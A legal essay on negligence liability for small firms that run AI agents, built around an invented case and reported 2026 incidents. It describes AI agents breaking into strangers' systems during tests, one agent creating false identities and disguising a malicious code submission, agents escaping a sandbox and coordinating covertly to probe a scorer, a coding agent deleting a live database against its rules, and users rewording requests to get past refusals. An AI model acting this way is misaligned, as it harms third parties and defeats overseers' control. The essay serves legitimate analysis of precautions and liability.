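# Reasonable care for smaller organizations that run capable AI agents

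## Negligence, AI agents and the organizations in question

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. It will probably govern much of the harm that AI agents do to strangers. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an account. Some of these models are offensive-capable, meaning they can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little human help. An organization without a dedicated security team can now run an agent built on such a model. If that agent breaks into someone else's computer, how much care should the organization have taken?

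In an invented case, a company of twenty people sells appointment software to dentists. It has two programmers and nobody whose job is security. Before a new release, it puts a copy of the software on a rented cloud machine, tells an agent to find every weakness it can, and closes for the weekend. An old configuration file in the copy lists the address of a backup server that the company stopped renting two years ago. The cloud provider has since assigned that address to a parts wholesaler in another state. The agent reads the file, probes the machine at that address and gets in through an unpatched administration page. While testing how far its access goes, it overwrites a table of orders. The wholesaler spends $60,000 on investigators and rebuilding its records, then sues.

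### The setup in the example

The software company is the deployer, the organization that runs the agent for its own purposes. The developer is the separate company that trained the model. The agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and produces a command, a program on the rented machine runs the command and returns the output, and the model produces the next command. This cycle can repeat thousands of times over a weekend with nobody present.

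The company thought of its rented machine as a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The agent could not reach the payroll files in the office, but it had an open connection to the internet, so the sandbox protected only the company.

Egress control limits the outside addresses that a sandbox can connect to, usually through a firewall that the agent cannot change. Under a "default-deny" rule, the firewall blocks every address that is not on a list. Here the list might have held two addresses, one for the service hosting the model and one for a server with testing tools. It would not have included the wholesaler's address unless a hurried programmer had filled it in from the same old configuration file.

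Live monitoring means watching an agent's actions as they happen, with the power to stop them. The watcher can be a person, or a program that pauses the agent whenever a command includes an unfamiliar address. The company had only a log, which a programmer read on Monday. The log would help the wholesaler work out what had happened to its orders, but it could not have saved them.

### What the wholesaler has to prove

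Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury, which English lawyers usually call damage. The claimant must show that its case is more likely true than not. Choi writes mainly about the companies that build models, but he adds that the same theory would hold users at fault for carelessly using systems that someone else trained.

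*Duty* means that the law required the defendant to take care toward the claimant. American courts now tend to define it broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and according to Choi most defendants do not contest it. Duty may be harder to establish for a stranger who lost only data or money than for one who was physically injured.

*Breach* means falling below the standard of care, the level of precaution the law demands. In practice, the wholesaler's lawyer would name an untaken precaution, a specific step the company should have taken but did not, such as the default-deny list.

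*Causation* has two parts. The wholesaler must show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, so its claim depends on which precaution the company failed to take. A default-deny list would almost certainly have kept the agent off the wholesaler's server, whereas reading the logs more carefully on Mondays would have changed nothing. The general kind of harm must also have been foreseeable. A deployer might argue that the agent's own unpredictable choice broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the loss. Choi finds that argument weak when a developer makes it, because releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself the careless act. The argument looks even weaker when it comes from a company that instructed its agent to carry out attacks.

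*Damage* is the actual loss. If the agent had entered the server but changed nothing and caused the wholesaler no loss, the wholesaler would have had no negligence claim, even though the company would have been just as careless.

### Reasonable care, and who judges it

Most disputes of this kind will depend on whether there was a breach. Choi separates ordinary care, which is how people usually behave, from reasonable care, which is how they should behave, and says modern law has moved from the first to the second. (Some American courts still tell juries to apply "ordinary care" when they mean reasonable care.) The difference would matter to the dental-software company. If most firms its size let agents run over the weekend with an open connection, that would settle the question under a test of ordinary care but would only be evidence under a test of reasonable care.

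The standard of care is objective. A newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver must both drive as a reasonable driver would, and Choi expects an unpaid hobbyist who builds AI models to be held to the techniques that any prudent modeler knows. Ignorance of a common precaution is no defense, but nobody has to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners don't yet use. What counts as reasonable also depends on the circumstances, including the type of system and its purpose. One well-known way to apply the standard is to weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent.

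Choi also sees a case for judging AI developers by the established customs of their profession, as courts judge doctors and lawyers, because AI practice changes quickly and experts disagree. That standard seems hard to apply to a dental-software company, because deployers come from every trade and running agents is not yet a profession with its own customs.

In the United States, the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it. The judge can decide breach instead of the jury only when the evidence allows only one answer. In England, a judge sitting alone decides both questions and gives reasons. American juries usually don't give reasons, so English and Commonwealth judgments often show more clearly how courts reason about breach.

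As of early December 2026, no appellate court appears to have set a standard of care for organizations that deploy AI agents. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights notes that there is no single authoritative federal standard for AI and predicts that courts will assemble one from a mix of sources. The law firm Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* describes trial courts as borrowing from products liability, professional malpractice and regulation. It also finds that courts have consistently treated the deployer as responsible for an AI system's acts.

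The closest appellate litigation concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute against unauthorized access to computers. PYMNTS describes a preliminary injunction against Perplexity AI's shopping agent, which had logged into people's Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The case went to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, and the website Enterprise DNA reports an August 2026 ruling from that court that treats agents as tools of whoever deploys them. That account is secondhand. Even if it is accurate, the ruling is about permission to enter a computer and would not establish how carefully the dental-software company had to restrict its agent.

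### Three ways a small organization gets an offensive-capable model

The most common way to run a capable agent is probably through a hosted model with the developer's safeguards switched on. The model runs on the developer's computers, the customer pays by use, and the developer screens requests for signs of hacking. It is debatable how much this screening stops. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a not very skilled hacker who used two hosted models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was doing authorized security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each by rewording the request. Both models are now old, and safeguards may have improved since. But Uren's point that legitimate testing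 and criminal hacking look alike without outside context does not depend on the models' age. In the invented case, the company really was testing its own software, and the developer's filter could not have detected that one address had changed hands.

Approved users can get hosted models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and first released it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, by Anthropic's count (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A three-person security consultancy might well qualify. Registration identifies the customer to the developer but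 doesn't show whether the customer's sandbox has a working firewall.

The remaining route is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, screening and banning users all require control over access to the model. Developers can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the files can often undo that training easily. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says it costs a few thousand dollars of computing to remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a leading model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Removal may not be necessary, since Fasano and colleagues got past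 GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and report that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

### How capable these models are, and what an attack costs

The strongest published result comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke into the network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median of 15.4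 hours and $168 per run. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra had a median of 42.6 hours and $429, which a twenty-person firm could still pay out of petty cash.

AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the figures do not show what the models would do for an ordinary customer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to apply the result to a bank, but weaker reasons not to apply it to the parts wholesaler, which had an unpatched administration page and nobody watching its network on a Saturday night.

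Open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly half a year. AISI's comparison from July 2026 put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from narrow tasks that test one skill at a time. The 7-month figure comes from attacks on whole simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. The newest estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI. It finds that GLM-5.3, which came out after AISI's comparison, scores about where the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. The two estimates use different tests and different models, so they do not show that the gap has started to widen again. If the gap stays near half a year, a downloadable model with the abilities that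 GPT-6.2 Astra showed in November 2026 would arrive around the middle of 2027. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

Open-weight models can already do some of this, less reliably. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Fasano and colleagues found that it can build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April, and CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable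 open-weight model. The security firm Irregular also tested it. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports successful multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violations of instructions. This combination is a concern for deployers, because a model that can attack other systems might also violate an instruction to stay inside the deployer's own.

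Price is not an obstacle. AISI estimated in July that a full-length run on one of its test networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model but a less capable one.

### Who is using them

Evidence about business use is thinner and comes from large companies. The House committees concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Their three main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and Airbnb uses one customized model to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer,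 which helps explain why spending figures are such a poor measure of this use.

The two Republican chairmen behind the report want American alternatives to these models, so they had a reason to stress how far the Chinese ones have spread. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists routine uses: customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. No comparable survey of small firms seems to exist. Low prices presumably attract them too, but it is unknown how many run a model with offensive capabilities as an agent, with tools and an internet connection.

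### What a frontier laboratory has and a small firm lacks

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs its models inside an apparatus that a customer mostly does not receive along with the model:

- **Control over the model in use.** The developer of a hosted model can monitor traffic, screen requests, ban a user or withdraw the model altogether. A firm that downloads an open-weight model starts with none of this, and a firm on a hosted service depends on controls that it cannot inspect or adjust.
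- **People paid to attack the system first.** When OpenAI could not rule out that its coming Astra model met its "Critical" threshold, which covers models able to attack many hardened real-world systems without human help, it scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. The dental-software company has two programmers, and they have a release to finish.
- **Staff to run the routine controls.** eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organizations running that model must handle access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing themselves.
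- **Early knowledge of what a model can do.** AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from November 10 to 13. OpenAI announced its own "Critical" rating at the launch in mid-November, but customers had to wait until December 1 for AISI's results.

Even organizations with all of this can fail to contain their agents. Agents at some of the best-equipped organizations escaped their test environments in 2026, and AISI published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behavior during one of its routine cyber evaluations.

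## What AI agents did to strangers' systems in 2026

### Irregular's tests and the connection nobody knew about

Irregular, the security firm that tested GLM-5.3, also builds hacking exercises that AI developers use to measure their models before release. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' computers while working on Irregular's exercises, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed for months. Irregular knows far more about security than a dental-software company does, but it is much smaller than the laboratories it works for, and any firm that rents a cloud machine could make the mistake behind these incidents. Irregular does not seem to have published its own account, so the facts come from Anthropic, beginning with its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

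Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to the instructions, everything was a simulation and the model had no internet access. But the machines could reach the open internet, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters that block hacking in the released products.

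In one exercise, the made-up target company had nearly the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the intended target, came across the real company's website and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs, taking login credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. A September follow-up from Anthropic adds that in the most aggressive run, the model downloaded every user's email address, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account. In the reasoning it wrote between actions, the model described the site as real but also treated it as part of the exercise, because the name matched and the site was reachable from the network.

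A second model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them for malware. That makes the number less alarming than it looked in July. One vendor was still harmed, because its scanner leaked credentials and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

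The third case involved an unreleased research model whose target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's application, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. (Anthropic first wrote that the model had entered several neighboring systems, then corrected this to one.) The model stopped after recognizing the name of a real company, but this may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

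The models got in without advanced hacking. Anthropic says they used weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login, which are common at companies like the parts wholesaler.

Anthropic reviewed its test runs only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on July 21. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on July 23, stopped its hacking tests that day, and by July 24 had found three incidents covering six harmful runs. It told Irregular and the three affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest break-ins dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

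In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the quit command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, and the oldest went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

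### What Anthropic says was missing

Anthropic said in July that the two companies could have checked every path to the internet before starting, watched the logs live, and read the transcripts or network records more carefully afterward. It said clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might also have helped. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

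It now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to break out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
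- The tester confirms that the task can actually be solved.
- The instructions say what is in and out of scope, and they phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
- A live monitor that knows the scope ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes outside it.

The January incident suggests that the list should also include a working way for the agent to give up, which takes very little effort to provide. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to quit a broken task, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

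Written limits help less than a firewall because their effect fades. Anthropic replayed the moments before Mythos 5's harmful actions with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The real runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Opus 4.7 responded better. In its replays, a forceful note that access was prohibited ended all further contact with the real company's site.

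Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behavior by the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that claim and said biased reasoning and recklessness were also to blame. Its researchers had shown the evidence from the PyPI run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly noted this in its reasoning for only about 1%. A deployer therefore can't count on a model to notice that it is on a stranger's machine, even when it has seen the evidence.

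### AISI left the connection open on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. It was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs, and it switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It has described such settings as common practice in frontier testing. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

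AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between July 25 and 28, 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one Mythos 5 agent's long attempt to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created false identities, used them to vouch for its own code, and emailed the project's maintainers. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Agents in later runs found and used notes and accounts it had left behind.

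The project had nothing to do with the test. In the technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), AISI says the agent appeared to have mistaken the project for part of the task.

A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. One member of the public ran the agent's code but, suspecting it was malicious, did so in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. The maintainers also spent time fending off an attack that a government body had accidentally caused, although it is hard to claim damages for lost time like this.

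AISI discovered the problem on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The response was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself.

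AISI says it used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations but not in this one. It also had no purpose-built live monitoring of the runs, and its instructions did not forbid the agents from deceiving people or misusing the connection. In some runs, a faulty prompt gave the agent the impression that no solution existed within the rules. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough. Willison was surprised to find no network sandboxing at all, but he thought the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" once AISI had combined open access with disabled filters.

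His criticism is fair, and it applies more strongly to a small organization that copies the setup. AISI at least had a security team to receive the alert, while the dental-software company would not have read its log until Monday.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident began in a sandbox that OpenAI had meant to seal. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach one internal service that supplied software packages and was itself connected to the internet. They got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

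From there they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to the unreleased model. According to the accompanying technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a small amount of private evaluation data into a public dataset.

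METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how so many agents became involved. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through the package service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Some agents took part even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and others refused to join.

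In July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. But METR later found that they had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. In their messages, the agents warned that the scorer would reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

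#### Who was harmed

Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and report the break-in to the police. Its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It also said that when staff tried to analyze the attack with hosted AI models, the developers' filters blocked the requests, because records of an attack closely resemble an attack itself. The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

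Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had also reached Modal Labs, a cloud company. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that the agents had taken over one Modal customer's application, which required no login, and launched parts of the attack from it, but had not compromised Modal's own platform. OpenAI also reported that during the incident agents had used credentials exposed online to enter four accounts, each on a different service. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

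#### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. The agents entered its production systems on July 11, and the company cut them off on July 13. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know whose agents they were. It later corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the attack lasted about four and a half days, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems.

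OpenAI didn't either. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a concerned customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. It made the connection on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had removed the agents, and only because agents had meanwhile attacked OpenAI's own computers and set off an alert there on July 19.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out the package service, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, repaired it and let hacking tests resume on July 7, and agents reached the internet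 again the next day.

METR did not examine OpenAI's detection or response. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on site and focused on the agents' behavior from July 7 to 13. The history of missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI's own account, though a company has little reason to invent warnings it failed to act on.

#### What OpenAI says was missing

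OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The filters and automatic reviews that protect its commercial products were also off. The technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that one unknown flaw does not expose the whole system.

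OpenAI says it also needed clearer rules on when to escalate a warning and who can stop a run. Under its new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Much of this work is expensive engineering, but a twenty-person firm can set a rule about who may stop a run at almost no cost.

### A lost database at PocketOS

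PocketOS, a small business that sells reservation software to car-rental firms, resembles the dental-software company more closely than any of these laboratories do. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the firm's live database in about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The agent was Cursor, an ordinary commercial coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had switched off its safeguards or asked it to attack anything.

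The agent had a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential problem blocked it, it looked for another way in. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see. Crane says that both Cursor's rules and his project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless someone asked for them.

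Crane found out almost immediately and reached Railway's managers within ten minutes, but the quick response did not help much because the deletion was already complete.

The incident caused about two days of disruption and emergency work, mostly at other small businesses. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. When he wrote his post, no one knew whether the data could be saved, and he believed three months of it were gone. Railway restored everything the next day from separate disaster backups, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting him.

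The two companies disagree about the missing precautions. Crane says he created the token only to manage web addresses, and that Railway never warned him the token could also delete data. He wanted tokens with narrower powers, a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, and backups stored elsewhere. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens already existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. He also concedes that Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours while its programming interface, which the agent used, carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface. Each company has a commercial reason to blame the other, but they agree that the agent could reach a credential far more powerful than its task required.

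### How much carries over to everyday use

The incidents at Irregular, AISI and OpenAI came from tests in which people removed the filters, told agents to attack something and ran the tests many times. Each of these makes a break-in more likely, so the number of incidents does not show how likely an office agent is to attack a stranger's system. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

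The developers also have evidence that their normal safeguards would have made a large difference. OpenAI found that running models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, which it sells to the public, would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. Both companies were assessing their own products, but the direction of the effect is easy to believe.

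The instructions triggered Anthropic's filters before the model had done anything, because they described a hacking exercise. The filters would therefore have blocked the legitimate test along with the break-ins. This gives a firm that wants an agent to attack its own software, such as the dental-software company, a reason to get approved access to a less restricted model or download an open-weight one, which would put it in roughly the same position as Irregular.

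Some of the behavior also appears in ordinary work. Anthropic gave its models simulated software, data and operations jobs that they could not finish without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic designed these jobs to provoke this behavior, so the percentages help compare models but don't predict how often it happens in an office. They suggest that choosing a model carefully is one way to take precautions.

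The 2026 incidents are closely relevant to a firm that runs security tests with an unfiltered model, and since that summer such a firm would struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable. They are much less relevant to a firm whose agent answers customers' emails through a hosted service. The PocketOS case is more useful for that firm, because PocketOS's agent did serious damage with a forgotten credential and no hacking.

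The table gives the main precautions that each organization later said were missing, and how long it took to notice.

| Incident | Missing precautions | Time from the harm to discovery by the responsible organization |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | Check of internet paths before each test; live monitoring; explicit scope; closer review of logs | About three months for the earliest July-disclosed case; about seven months for the January case |
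| AISI | Network limits; live monitoring of the runs; instructions against misusing the connection; solvable tasks | Three days, then under an hour to stop all runs |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Monitoring of agents' reasoning; independent layers of control; clear rules for stopping a run | Nine days after entry to Hugging Face's systems, which Hugging Face itself had ended after two |
| PocketOS | Narrow access tokens; confirmation or delay before deletion; separate backups | Minutes, but after the deletion was complete |

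## Deciding to whom care is owed and for which losses

The parts wholesaler had never dealt with the dental-software company before the company's agent broke in. That does not defeat a negligence claim, because American courts long ago stopped requiring a contract between the careless party and the injured party. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the maker of his car although he had bought it from a dealer. The kind of loss the wholesaler suffered is more likely to be a problem, because negligence law protects people's bodies and belongings much more readily than their money.

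### Creating a danger and failing to stop one

In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a case about stolen employee data, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court explained that throughout the common law, anyone who acts must take reasonable care against the unreasonable risks the act creates, but people generally have no duty to protect or rescue someone from a danger they had no part in creating. The court added that many negligence opinions never discuss duty, because judges presume it once the defendant's conduct has created a risk.

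The second half of the rule can produce harsh results. In *Chief Constable of the Hertfordshire Police v Van Colle* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also ruled on the claim of a man who had reported threats to the police. An inspector declined to look at the threatening messages or make a note of the meeting. The judges held that the police owed him no duty of care. Their reasons were particular to policing, but the result also fits the general rule, since the police had not made the threats.

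A deployer acts when it starts an agent. The dental-software company picked the model, wrote the task, supplied the tools and the open connection, and started the run. Its lawyer might still argue that the company only failed to act, because it didn't install a firewall or watch the agent. UPMC, the hospital system in *Dittman*, made a similar argument, saying that it had merely possessed its employees' data and that criminals had created the risk. The court disagreed, because collecting the data and storing it on an internet-accessible system without adequate security was itself an act. The software company's argument would be weaker than UPMC's, since no criminal came between the company and the wholesaler.

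Some organizations have a better claim to be bystanders. For example, the Modal Labs customer whose application OpenAI's agents used in their attack on Hugging Face did not start any agent. A court would probably ask whether the customer should have realized that an intruder was likely to use its application to harm others. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applies roughly this test when a defendant's carelessness gives a criminal an opportunity.

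### Escaped detainees and escaped agents

The classic case on liability for someone else's escape is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In September 1962, three officers were supervising a group of Borstal trainees, young offenders in custody, on Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. Seven trainees escaped at night while the officers slept. They cast off one yacht and hit another, owned by the Dorset Yacht Company, which they then boarded and damaged further. The earlier Court of Appeal judgment, *Dorset Yacht Company Ltd v Home Office*, puts the repairs at about £1,300 and identifies an insurer as the real claimant. The yacht company alleged that the officers had gone to bed against instructions and that five of the seven trainees had escaped from custody before. Weinrib, in *The Dorset Yacht Case*, calls the company's suit against the Home Office, which was responsible for the officers,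 almost unprecedented in British legal history.

The House of Lords decided only the preliminary question of whether the officers could have owed the yacht's owner a duty of care if these facts were true. Four of the five judges said they could. The Home Office had argued that no earlier case supported such a duty, that it could not be liable for what other people chose to do, and that its public role should protect it from being sued. Lord Reid replied that the general principle of taking care toward one's neighbor should apply unless there was a good reason to exclude it. He also thought the trainees' choice did not break the chain of causation, because people trying to get off an island at night are very likely to take a boat. Lord Diplock limited the duty to owners of property near the place of detention that the trainees were likely to take or damage while getting away, so it did not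 cover everyone an escaper might rob later.

Much of this reasoning also applies to AI agents. The officers controlled the trainees, had reason to expect an escape, and could have kept one person awake to watch them. The software company controlled its agent's connection but left the agent unattended over the weekend. A model's record of leaving its test environment would matter in the same way as the trainees' record of escapes.

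The Home Office's best argument was that the trainees were responsible for their own crimes. A deployer cannot make that argument about an agent, which has no legal responsibility of its own. A California statute also bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense to civil liability (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The software company's position is weaker still because it chose to run the agent and told it to attack, whereas the Home Office had to hold the trainees.

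Lord Diplock's limit is much harder to apply to AI agents. Yachts moored off Brownsea Island were obviously at risk, but an agent with an open internet connection is equally close to every machine on the network. A court might instead ask whose addresses, names or credentials the deployer had left where the agent would find them. The wholesaler would pass that test because its address was in the old configuration file. A business that the agent found by scanning random addresses might not pass, though it is hard to see why it deserves less protection.

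American judges have argued about the same problem since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). In that case, a railroad guard dislodged a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railroad owed care only to people it could foresee endangering. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes care to everyone, and that a jury should decide when an injury is too remote for liability. Under Andrews's approach, a jury would at least hear the claim of the business the agent found at random.

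### Damaged property and lost money

The trainees damaged a physical object, but an agent is more likely to leave its victim with stolen passwords, a weekend offline and an investigator's bill. Under the economic loss rule, a careless person usually does not have to pay for purely financial loss suffered by someone with whom they have no contract or other special relationship. The rule does not cover financial loss that follows from damage to the claimant's own body or property. If a careless driver hits a bakery, the baker can claim for the days the shop was closed as well as for the damaged wall.

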